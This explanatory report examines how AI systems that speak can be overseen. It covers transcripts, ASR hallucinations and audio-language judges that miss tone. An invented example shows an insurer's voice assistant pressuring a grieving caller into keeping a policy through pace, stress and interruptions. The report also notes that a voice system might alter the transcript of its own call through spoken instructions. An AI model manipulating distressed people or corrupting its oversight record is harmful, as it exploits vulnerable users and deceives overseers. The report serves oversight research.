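# Overseeing AI systems whose behavior lies in audio and other signals that people review poorly

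## Why recorded speech is hard to oversee

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it did and deciding whether to leave it running, correct it or switch it off. Overseers can read what a system writes, but many systems now speak. They answer phones, take bookings and teach languages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, the company's assistant, through features such as voice and dictation. People could listen to only a small fraction of that audio.

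Overseers therefore work at the end of a chain. It starts with the signal, the raw record of what a system did, which here is a sound recording. Software turns the signal into a machine report, such as a transcript, summary, label, score or explanation. The overseer is the person or team who must use the report to decide whether a claim about the system's behavior is true. Software can also make one report from another, as when it summarizes a transcript, and the summary can then recover what the transcript left out only by guesswork.

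Suppose an insurance company puts a voice assistant on its cancellation line. A caller who is crying wants to end a policy after a death in the family. The assistant offers a cheaper plan and adds, "Take all the time you need. I just don't want you to lose your cover." These words seem kind in a transcript, but in the recording the assistant starts before the caller has finished, talks fast, stresses the word "lose" and speaks again at every pause, until the caller gives up and keeps the policy. The pressure is paralinguistic, meaning that it lies in how the assistant speaks (tone, pace, loudness, emotion) rather than in the words.

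The case is invented, but the voice controls it depends on exist. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model for phone calls whose tone, pace and style developers can set through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model. An instruction to sound upbeat and keep customers might be enough to make the model pressure them, even if nobody asked for pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026) pointed out that when OpenAI released an earlier voice model in May, developers were still responsible for building guardrails and evaluation. So the overseer here is probably someone at the insurance company who has a dashboard and a great many calls to review.

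### What makes a recording slow to review

A reviewer who listened at normal speed for eight hours without a break could hear 96 five-minute calls. A phone line with 100,000 such calls a day would need more than a thousand reviewers to hear them all. Faster playback helps if only the words matter, but it changes the pace of the speech, which is part of what the reviewer of the cancellation call has to judge.

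Recorded speech is harder to review than text. A reader can skim a page, jump back two paragraphs, or search a million pages for "cancel", while a listener has to take the recording in order. A word search also can't find a problem such as a voice speeding up. Software can search for speed or loudness, but its output is another machine report, and someone has to decide how far to trust it. Even people who listen to the recording hear imperfectly, and reading a transcript first can change what they hear.

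Privacy also limits review. People say things on a call that they would not want a stranger to replay, and a voice can identify the speaker even after software has removed every name. A company may therefore have good reasons to let few people listen, or to keep no recording at all. The calls that reviewers may hear are then a selected sample. If distressed callers are less willing than cheerful ones to share their recordings (which seems plausible, but is a guess), that sample will underrepresent the calls that matter most here.

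### The software between the sound and the overseer

The transcript is the most familiar machine report on speech. Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text, which people then search, quote and file as if it were the call. The software gets some words wrong, but even with every word right, an ordinary transcript of the cancellation call would omit pace and emphasis because the format has no place for them.

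An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input as well as text. An overseer can use one as a machine judge, a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, by giving it the recording and asking whether the assistant pressured the caller. Such a judge could process all 100,000 calls and pass on the few that a person should hear. But the recording also contains the words, so a judge that answers "no pressure" may have based that answer on the tone or only on the kindly sentence, and the overseer can't tell which from the score.

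A judge can fail to report something that is there (a miss) or report something that is not (a false alarm). Suppose the assistant presses the caller in 20 calls out of 10,000, and a judge misses a quarter of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other calls. It flags 15 bad calls and about 200 good ones. An overseer who listens to every flagged call will find that roughly one in 14 is a real case, which is tedious but workable. The five missed calls are a worse problem because they are among some 9,785 calls that the judge passed, and nobody has any particular reason to listen to those.

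### Voice models that listen while they speak

Early voice assistants left a fairly clear record for oversight, because they worked from text. ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models, one to transcribe the user, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) acknowledge in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such chains ignored cues like tone and pacing. The next design, Advanced Voice Mode, took in and produced sound within a single model, but still waited for its turn to speak.

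GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article on the release, compares it to a telephone line rather than a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to talk, stay quiet, interrupt or murmur "mhmm". The lab Kyutai released an earlier full-duplex model, Moshi, in 2024.

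A conversation of this kind has no clean turns, but much of the software around it needs them. Uberti and Malkani report that this includes parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure. A server therefore creates turns, using partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is. It keeps the newest message provisional because the text, the timing and even the speaker may change as more sound arrives. A brief "okay" from the assistant while the user talks may never become a message. In the displayed conversation, the server favors keeping the assistant's replies coherent, even when the user spoke in the middle of one.

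All this makes sense for a chat window, but it is worrying for the cancellation line. If the system talks over a crying caller, the log could show two separate messages, one after the other, and hide the overlap. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-Live-1 can also supply the transcript itself. An insurer that relies on this transcript gets its record of the call from the system it is trying to check.

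### What OpenAI measured, and what it left out

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the July models; a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, has a separate card. The July card describes two sets of tests. For the first, OpenAI took recordings from users who had chosen to share them, removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response for safety. For the second, it wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them into speech.

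These are some of the scores for the main model and its predecessor, where higher is safer:

| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
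| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Emotional reliance is, roughly, unhealthy attachment to the assistant or dependence on it. This category and mental health are the closest to the cancellation call, and in both, the large gains on synthetic prompts disappear on real ones. OpenAI warns that strong synthetic results may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and users push more persistently. It also warns against treating results on either set as the rate of failure in daily use, because it deliberately made both sets hard.

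OpenAI describes the fall in emotional reliance from 0.88 to 0.82 as slight and not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly explain it. It does not give the number of prompts. If each score is the share of replies that passed, and the two models' results are independent samples, a drop of this size would reach the usual 5% threshold at about 270 prompts per model, so the set was probably smaller than that. With 200 prompts, the 95% range for the true change would run from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about one. The result is weak evidence of a decline, not evidence that nothing changed. The case for a decline is a bit stronger than the statistics alone suggest, because OpenAI built the real-prompt set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, which should, if anything, have favored the newer model.

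The larger gap in the card is that OpenAI does not state who or what scored the replies, or whether the grader heard or read them. This may matter little for illicit behavior, since dangerous instructions are dangerous in any tone, but it could matter a great deal for emotional reliance. A grader who read the cancellation assistant's lines would pass them, and the score would reflect the words but miss the tone. OpenAI does not explain the transcription step either. The transcript may have been used for grading, for privacy checks, or even as the model's input.

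OpenAI was more explicit two years earlier in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the generation of model behind Advanced Voice Mode. The company wrote that it scored only the text of spoken output, except where the audio itself needed evaluation, as with voice cloning. Its moderation software also worked from transcripts. OpenAI acknowledged that transcripts could omit background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice, and it reported its testers' concern that false information might be more persuasive when the model spoke emotively. These statements don't settle what the graders did in 2026, but the question is worth asking because scoring a voice model by its text was recently normal practice at OpenAI.

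The July card also describes safeguards that act during a call. Software checks what the user and the model say, and it can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for these checks. It did publish such figures for a narrow check on the 2024 model, a classifier that checked for any voice other than the approved one. On OpenAI's English test conversations, the classifier missed no meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms were false. It is much harder to establish whether the assistant is pressuring a caller, which may be part of why the card gives no comparable figure for that.

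Before release, OpenAI also had internal and external red teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave) attack GPT-Live in several languages with the live checks switched off. They first tested a version with no safety training, then ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. The tests covered emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and distorted audio, among other things. OpenAI concludes that its mitigations are robust, but it doesn't report how many testers took part or how often they succeeded, so an outside overseer has to rely on the company's own judgment. OpenAI has also promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term after launch.

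### Three claims an overseer may have to verify

If the caller's sister complains to the insurer, the insurer may have to establish any of three things, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

The first is what was said, such as whether the assistant told the caller that they would lose their cover. Even a transcript with errors is a good index for this, because the overseer can use it to find the right ten seconds of the recording and quickly play them. If the audio is clear, that will usually settle what was said.

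A transcript can help the overseer find a passage, but it doesn't record tone, so the overseer must listen to the audio or rely on a judge that did. Even after replaying the clip, two people may disagree about whether the voice was pressing or merely brisk. They need something to compare it with, such as the same sentence spoken neutrally, or the way the assistant speaks to callers who are not crying. They also need more than ten seconds of audio, because an interruption that would mean little alone can amount to pressure when it is the fourth in a minute.

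The hardest claim to support is that something never happened. "Our assistant does not press distressed callers" is a statement about every call, including those that nobody recorded and those that the judge passed, so no clip can prove it, though one could refute it. The insurer can point to thousands of reports that don't mention pressure, but how much they support the claim depends on how often the judge would have missed it. With the invented figures above, five of those reports are for bad calls. If the reports are plain transcripts, the lack of any mention of tone is not evidence, because they would leave out tone even if the assistant had pressed every caller.

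## What a machine transcript keeps, loses and invents

A machine transcript of the cancellation call would keep most of the words, in order, with a time and a speaker label beside each line. It would lose almost everything else in the recording. Some of that is lost before the software processes any words, and some is lost because of settings that the insurer could change.

### From sound to text

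The phone line compresses the sound, which can blur faint or distant voices. Many systems then use software called a voice activity detector to mark which stretches contain speech, and discard the rest. This removes long pauses, sobbing and the sound of a slammed door. The transcript may still show a gap between two timestamps, but the gap looks the same whether the caller was thinking, crying or away from the phone.

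The recognizer turns the remaining audio into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A neural network called the encoder condenses the spectrogram into numbers that help to predict words. Those numbers probably retain some information about tone and loudness, but the transcript omits it because the developers trained the system to produce plain text.

A second network, the decoder, generates that text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the words already written. It calculates probabilities for many candidates but outputs only one. A word chosen at 51% over an alternative at 49% therefore looks the same in the transcript as a word with no serious alternative, unless the service also supplies confidence scores and somebody reads them.

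The decoder usually writes a single line of text, so it handles overlapping speech poorly. In *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, evidence given to a House of Lords committee in 2025, the University of York linguist Harrington described overlapping speech that machine transcripts left out completely, although a person could hear it easily. The transcripts sometimes left out neighboring sentences too.

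The last step is to clean up the transcript. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. When the team collected its transcripts in October 2023, most of the services deleted fillers such as "um" by default. Amazon's kept them, along with half-spoken words, and OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recognizer, sometimes removed repeated words. All six people with aphasia whom the team asked preferred the tidiest style, which they felt was closest to what they had meant to say. But a doctor tracking a patient's recovery might want every stumble. So might the overseer of the cancellation line, because shortening "I, I just, um, I want to" to "I want to" removes some evidence of the caller's state.

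### What word error rate counts

Developers usually grade a recognizer by its word error rate. They line up its transcript with one that a person has made carefully, then count the words that the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). They divide the total by N, the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. In an example from Harrington's evidence, a suspect's 100-word statement includes "I did not do it". If the software drops "not", the error rate is 1%, but the suspect appears to have confessed. If it keeps "not" but misspells five "ums", the rate is 5% and the meaning has not changed. Anyone who chose the transcript with the lower error rate would therefore choose the one with the false confession.

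Testers usually strip some fillers and repetitions from both texts before counting, and the score also depends on how many they strip. Mei and colleagues found that this choice could reverse a ranking. On the same recordings of people with aphasia, Whisper beat Amazon's service when they stripped little and lost to it when they stripped a lot.

### Poor recordings and unfamiliar accents

Speech recognition systems from 2023 did very badly on the kind of audio that police often collect. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, tested eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with four people talking over instruments at varying distances from a phone. Some systems made no errors on a clear recording of one woman introducing herself, but the best result on the rehearsal was a word error rate of 50%, from Whisper. Saving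 the rehearsal clip in a different file format raised that rate to 57.6%.

Whisper's attempts also show that a transcript with more wrong words can get a better error rate. In March 2023 it wrote only 21 of the 116 words, all correct, for an error rate of 82%. In June it wrote about 80 words, of which some 22 were wrong, and its error rate fell to 50%. The shorter transcript might well be safer for a court or an overseer, because it contains nothing false. Other errors were fluent but bizarre. One system turned a question about a hand signal into "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" Some of the errors were due to the audio. In an experiment that Loakes cites, which used part of the same rehearsal, the best 11 of 40 human transcribers got only 50% to 62% of the material right.

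Harrington's evidence includes similar errors from outside the rehearsal room. In a recording from a noisy pub, one system wrote "drug coverage" for "dragon curry", an error that might draw a detective's attention. "Muddy", spoken in a West Yorkshire accent, was transcribed as "moody". Whisper got almost a third of the words wrong for one speaker who mumbled.

Transcription accuracy can vary between speakers even when they share an accent and the recordings are clear. In a 2023 study that Loakes summarizes, Harrington and Hughes tested Amazon's recognizer on 99 speakers of standard southern British English. The average error rate was 20%, but individual speakers ranged from 11.2% to 33%. Speaking rate was the only voice feature they examined that predicted the errors. An overseer can therefore tell little from a vendor's average about how well the software transcribed a particular caller.

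### Words that nobody spoke

Recognizers also produce sentences with no basis in the sound, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Hallucinations tended to change between runs, so they compared the two transcripts of each recording and checked the suspicious cases by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method missed any hallucination that came out the same both times.

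Many of the inventions were harmless, but 38% of the affected transcripts included violence, made-up facts about people or false claims to authority. One speaker was retelling a story in which a boy takes an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". Other transcripts ended with an invented line thanking the audience for watching. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers with aphasia (1.7%, against 1.2% for other speakers) and of recordings with a larger share of silence.

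When the team reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced inventions. It found none in five rival services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) contradicts that conclusion. In that study, people checked the output of seven recognizers, three of them from Nvidia, against real recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers picked clips on which the recognizers disagreed. But the clips were ordinary business speech, and some inventions appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

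Silence is still the hardest case. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of empty-room noise and 600 clips of music. It wrote words for 26 of the noise clips and 97% of the music clips. Zolkepli attributes this to the decoder, which is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio gives it little information, the decoder writes what usually comes next in text, and it has had little training in writing nothing. Newer recognizers have the same problem to a lesser degree. In tests on noise reported in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that should have produced none.

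Word error rate can't measure the text a recognizer invents for a silent clip. As *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, the measure needs a reference transcript with words in it. It divides the number of errors by the number of words in that transcript, which is zero for a silent clip. Testers who drop silent clips for this reason also drop the clips on which recognizers invent the most text.

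On the cancellation line, the short inventions worry me less than they should worry the insurer's lawyers.

The most frequently invented words in *HALAS* included "okay", "yeah" and "yes". If the assistant asks whether the caller would like to keep the policy and the caller only cries, an invented "okay" makes the transcript show consent that the caller never gave. A second recognizer may not expose the error, because different systems can invent the same words. Barański and colleagues found 13 words and phrases, including "okay", that all seven systems they tested invented.

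The available remedies have drawbacks. A voice activity detector removes silence before the decoder can fill it, but it removes pauses and sobbing too. Developers can also train a recognizer to write nothing when no one is speaking. One Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips. But it recovered 41.1% of phrases that people might really say, against 69.8% for large-v3, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. Zolkepli got a better balance by training on both silence and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, which cut the empty-room figure to one clip in 42 and raised recovery to 82.7%. The improved model still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, though these were chosen because a recognizer had failed on them.

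Software that looks for invented text after transcription is not yet reliable. The best detector in *HALAS*, which uses the recognizer's internal numbers, caught 58.5% of the clips with invented text, and only 53.9% of its alarms were right. Language models given only the transcript did worse, as one would expect, since an invented "okay" reads like a real one. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports their F1 score, which combines these two measures, as 32.8%, against 56.1% for the best detector.

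Speech recognizers built on large language models can fail in further ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collects cases in which they translated speech, repeated a phrase in a loop, dropped most of what someone said, or obeyed a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. Because the collection consists of failures, it doesn't show how often they happen in everyday use. Recognizers that obey spoken instructions are a problem for oversight because a voice system could in principle say something that alters the record of its own call.

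### When the background changes the meaning

A transcript can mislead even when every word is right. For *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) built clips in which the speech sounds harmful but the background makes it innocent. In an invented example, "hit him again, harder" is alarming by itself but ordinary over a boxing bell and a cheering crowd. The team generated videos of 50 scenes, including farms, kitchens, emergencies and sports, kept the soundtracks, and added ten lines of synthetic speech to each.

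Three annotators checked 50 of the clips. They judged 92.0% harmful from the speech alone, and 95.3% benign once they could hear the background. (The second figure matches 143 of 150, so it seems to be a share of individual judgments, not clips.) Whisper transcribed the synthetic speech with a word error rate of 2.64%, so an overseer reading only that nearly perfect transcript would still have misjudged most of the clips.

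The team designed the clips to produce this reversal, so the percentages do not measure how often it happens in ordinary recordings. Twelve audio-language models that received the full clips still refused 17.8% to 66.2% of the harmless requests, so access to the sound does not solve the problem. Every model refused less often when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests that even a line such as "crowd cheering" would make a transcript more useful.

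Background sound can also enter a report as if it were part of the event. In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* described a Heber City police report in which an officer turned into a frog. The department was testing Code Four, a program that drafts reports from body-camera footage. A sergeant said the program had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the account.

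The origin of the story is less clear than the coverage suggests. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that in October the city's police chief told a very similar story he had heard from his son-in-law at another Utah department. In that version the film was "Harry Potter". There may have been two such reports, or one whose details changed as people retold it.

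### Why a plausible error is more dangerous

An error as absurd as the frog is easy to notice, and it gives the reader reason to check the rest of the page. FOX 13 News then watched the Heber City police stage a traffic stop to test the program again. The new draft looked fairly normal but still needed corrections, so a busy officer could more easily have signed it uncorrected.

*Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a York study by Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, measured how common such errors are in interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The researchers kept one voice per recording and transcribed up to five minutes of each with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed for verbatim transcription. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. Of the substitutions, 32.4% changed the meaning but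 still made sense in context, and 63.4% of those also sounded like the real word.

Multiplying these figures gives about two words in every hundred that are wrong and change the meaning but still read naturally, or about three a minute at 150 words a minute. The recordings were research interviews without overlapping voices, so a transcript of a police interview could easily contain more of these errors.

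People who check a transcript against the audio miss many of these errors, partly because reading the words first changes what they hear. In an experiment that Harrington describes, the software wrote "Yeah I know" where the speaker had said "But yeah, no", turning a denial into an acknowledgment. Only 40% of participants corrected it. This is one example, and other errors may be easier to catch.

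Better software may lower the error rate faster than it reduces this danger. A decoder favors likely sentences, so its mistakes tend to be likely sentences too. A reader who has found nothing wrong in twenty pages will also probably read the next one less carefully.

The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tested Draft One, a rival to Code Four, with a setting that inserts obvious errors which deputies must remove before they can continue. The setting made deputies read the drafts, but it also used up much of the time the software was supposed to save, and the office did not keep the product. Removing obvious errors shows that a deputy has read the page, but not that the deputy would notice "I know" in place of "no". Park Record also reports that Draft One does not retain its original draft, so nobody can later compare it with the version the officer signed.

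### Where transcripts are accurate

The results show that machine transcripts are now very accurate on clear speech, but that accuracy falls quickly in other conditions. The table adds figures from *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026), which tested two audio-language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B.

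| Recording | System | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear synthetic speech | Whisper large-v3 | 2.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| English read aloud | Whisper large-v3 | 3.5% | Zolkepli |
| Parliamentary speeches in English | Two audio-language models | 7.0% and 7.2% | Waldendorf and colleagues |
| Punjabi English interviews, one voice | CrisperWhisper | 10.3% | Harrington and colleagues |
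| Telephone conversations in English | Two audio-language models | 18.7% and 20.9% | Waldendorf and colleagues |
| Real Malaysian speech | Whisper large-v3 | 31.8% | Zolkepli |
| Speech mixed with noise | Whisper large-v3 | 34.5% | Zolkepli |

The systems differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But even for Whisper large-v3 alone, the figures range from 2.6% to 34.5%, depending on the recording. The low figures come from recordings in which people speak clearly, one at a time, in a form of speech that the software handles well. Invented text follows the same pattern. Using automatic labels, Waldendorf and colleagues found it in 1.1% of the English parliamentary clips for both models, and in 15.8% and 20.6% of the telephone clips. The telephone figures are rough, because the team had tuned its labeling rule on parliamentary speech.

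The two sides of the cancellation call belong at opposite ends of this table. The assistant's voice is synthetic, and if the insurer records it on a separate channel, the transcript of what it offered should be close to perfect. The caller is upset, on a phone, and silent for long stretches, all of which make transcription errors more likely. Someone should listen to the recording before the insurer treats the caller's "okay" as agreement to keep the policy.

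## Whether audio-language judges use the sound

Researchers already use audio-language models to judge speech. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), a test of expressive speech, uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to choose the better of two spoken replies. As with the judge on the cancellation line, the score alone doesn't show whether Gemini used the voice or only the words.

An experimenter can test whether a judge uses the sound by recording the same words with two deliveries that call for different answers. A judge that ignores the delivery will give the same answer for both recordings and be wrong about one of them. The experimenter can also make the words and the voice conflict, for example by having a cheerful voice say "I'm heartbroken", and see which one the judge's answer matches.

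### Neutral words in an expressive voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion in speech. It includes neutral sentences spoken in an emotional voice, speech whose words and tone agree, sarcastic speech whose words and tone clash, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. The researchers gave audio to five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Baichuan-Omni-1.5) and only text to a sixth, Qwen3-Instruct.

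On neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", these five named the speaker's emotion correctly for 16.5% to 34.9% of the recordings. Random guessing would score 12.5%. A fairer baseline allows for each model's habits, since a model that often answers "sad" will be right about some sad recordings by luck:

expected accuracy by luck = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here p is the share of the model's answers that name a given emotion, and q is the share of recordings that express it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the sum is 12.8%, and the model scored 34.9%, so it got some information from the voice. But its answers clustered on "neutral", the emotion the words suggested.

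On laughs and sighs, which contain no words, the five models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. Some of the difficulty may come from the recordings, because no model scored above 43.1% even when words and tone agreed, and the main results include no score for human listeners.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven newer models on a physical sensation, pain. The 4,658 recordings came from 51 people who each held a hand in near-freezing or warm water while they read neutral sentences and rated their pain aloud. The models were gpt-realtime and gpt-realtime-mini from OpenAI, gemini-3.5-flash and gemini-3.1-pro-preview from Google, and the open models Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Kimi-Audio-7B.

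When the speakers stated their rating, the models separated pain from no pain with a balanced accuracy of 89.1% to 99.7%. On the neutral sentences, they scored 48.1% to 50.2%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of pain recordings and the share of pain-free recordings that a model gets right, so a model that always answers "no pain" scores 50%. Most of the models gave that answer nearly every time. OpenAI's gpt-realtime instead reported pain in 85.0% of the pain-free recordings, compared with 6.3% when it had only the transcript. Its balanced accuracy implies that it also reported pain in about 84% of the pain recordings, so the sound changed its answers but did not help it tell the two groups apart.

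The voices did contain some evidence, since a conventional classifier that used 88 measurements of the sound reached 65.7%. But that score is modest, and people might find the task hard too, so an overseer shouldn't conclude from this test that the same models would miss open sobbing.

### Words that contradict the voice

On the cancellation line, the assistant says "Take all the time you need" while rushing and interrupting the caller. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, a benchmark built from similar contradictions between words and sound. It has 2,000 examples, 200 for each of ten tasks: age, gender, emotion, pitch, volume, speed, vocal range, intonation, speaker identity and number of speakers. In each example, a synthetic voice makes a false claim about itself. An elderly voice might claim to be a child's, or several voices might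 say that only one person is talking. The question asks about the sound, and the answer options include both the truth and the false claim.

The team tested two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio, and ten open ones: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Audio Flamingo 2 and 3, Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1, VITA-Audio and SALMONN. On average, the twelve chose the acoustic truth 15.33% of the time and the false claim 64.34% of the time. Most of the questions seem to have four options, so models that merely failed to register the voice should have scored about 25%, the same as random guessing. They scored lower because the words led them to a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o Audio was the most extreme, choosing the truth 8.6% of the time and the claim 81.55% of the time.

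Both models used the sound better when the clips were played backward, which supports this explanation. Reversing a clip makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, loudness and much of the tone. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 43.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.7% to 39.9%.

A model's accuracy on one vocal attribute is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Audio Flamingo 2 identified the speaker's gender in 99% of clips but never got the emotion right, while Kimi-Audio got the emotion right in 79% and the gender in 24.5%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks can be misleading too. Step-Audio-R1 had the best score of the twelve models, 54.5%, on the paralinguistic part of MMSU, a test that is not designed to make the words conflict with the voice, but scored only 17.45% on VoxParadox.

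Pang and colleagues asked people to check 200 of the examples. When the question was about the voice, 80.9% of individual answers matched the intended label. But on the emotion clips, even a majority vote matched it only 60% of the time, so those labels are less certain. The benchmark is also adversarial by design, so its percentages don't show how often a judge would err on everyday calls.

A written transcript can have the same effect as misleading speech. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, paired recordings with text that contradicted the voice, such as a transcript that described a female speaker as male. They tested Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN, DeSTA2.5, Audex, Phi-4-multimodal and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. They scored SALMONN differently, and the other five models followed the text in 78% of the conflicting items on average. In LISTEN, adding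 the transcript of a neutral sentence to the recording cut Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9% to 41.7%. An insurer that gives its judge the transcript along with the call may be making the judge rely less on the sound.

### Information that never reaches the answer

Researchers can check whether a model encodes information from the sound by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact such as the speaker's emotion from the model's internal numbers. Pang and colleagues found that probes on Audio Flamingo 3 did much better than the model's own answers across the ten tasks. Li and colleagues found that a probe on the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B detected pain with 74.1% balanced accuracy, although the model's answers were at chance.

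The studies found the loss at different stages. Li and colleagues found that the evidence of pain faded as the audio passed through deeper layers. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) found that useful acoustic information was still recoverable in the last layer, but that the model failed to turn it into the letter of the right answer. There may be a loss at each stage, and its size probably depends on the model and the attribute.

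Training helps, as expected if the information is present. Pang and colleagues gave the language model access to earlier audio layers and trained it to prefer answers that the sound supported. Audio Flamingo 3's score rose from 17.4% to 65.2% on VoxParadox and from 37.7% to 54.8% on the paralinguistic part of MMSU. *ParaS2S* (2025) describes a judge trained on identical sentences spoken in different styles, because ordinary models tended to infer the tone from the words. Both methods require retraining the model, which an insurer that rents a commercial judge usually can't do.

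### Judges compared with human listeners

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, asked GPT-4o-Audio to compare pairs of clips for pronunciation, speaking rate, speaker identity and speech quality. With a simple prompt, the model was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 76.2% for two human annotators. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised its score to 66.9%. It fell furthest behind people at telling which speaker was faster, scoring 46.9% with the simple prompt and 55.3% with the improved one, compared with 77.8% for people.

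A larger comparison came a year later. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *ParaPairAudioBench*, assembled 5,175 pairs of recorded human speech and asked which clip better fitted an instruction about style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender. For every attribute except rate, the judge could also call a tie. People were right 79.2% of the time on a sample of 250 pairs. The five judges averaged about 47%, which is 32 points lower:

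| Judge | Overall accuracy | Speaking rate | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2% | 91.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 88.9% | 49.7% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 50.2% | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 46.4% | 77.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 44.0% | 61.9% | 36.7% |
| SpeechJudge-7B | 33.8% | 48.0% | 32.9% |

GPT-4o Audio did far better on speaking rate here than in Manakul and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that both clips in each pair contained the same sentence, and they may also have differed more in pace.

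Emphasis matters on the cancellation line, where the assistant stresses the word "lose". When one of two clips stressed the target word, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right clip 82.3% of the time. When neither clip stressed it, the model correctly answered that they were tied only 19.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for people. If asked which of two calls puts more pressure on the caller, a judge like this would usually name one even if both were fine.

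Jeon and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on style fell from 83.8% when both clips had the same words to 36.6% when the words differed. They conclude that the judges rely heavily on text, but ties probably explain most of the drop. SpeechJudge-7B got 65.6% of the same-word pairs right but only 1.7% of all style ties, so most of the same-word pairs cannot have been ties. If none were, the published totals imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on pairs that were not ties fell from about 84% to 74% when the words differed.

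### The counterfactual audit

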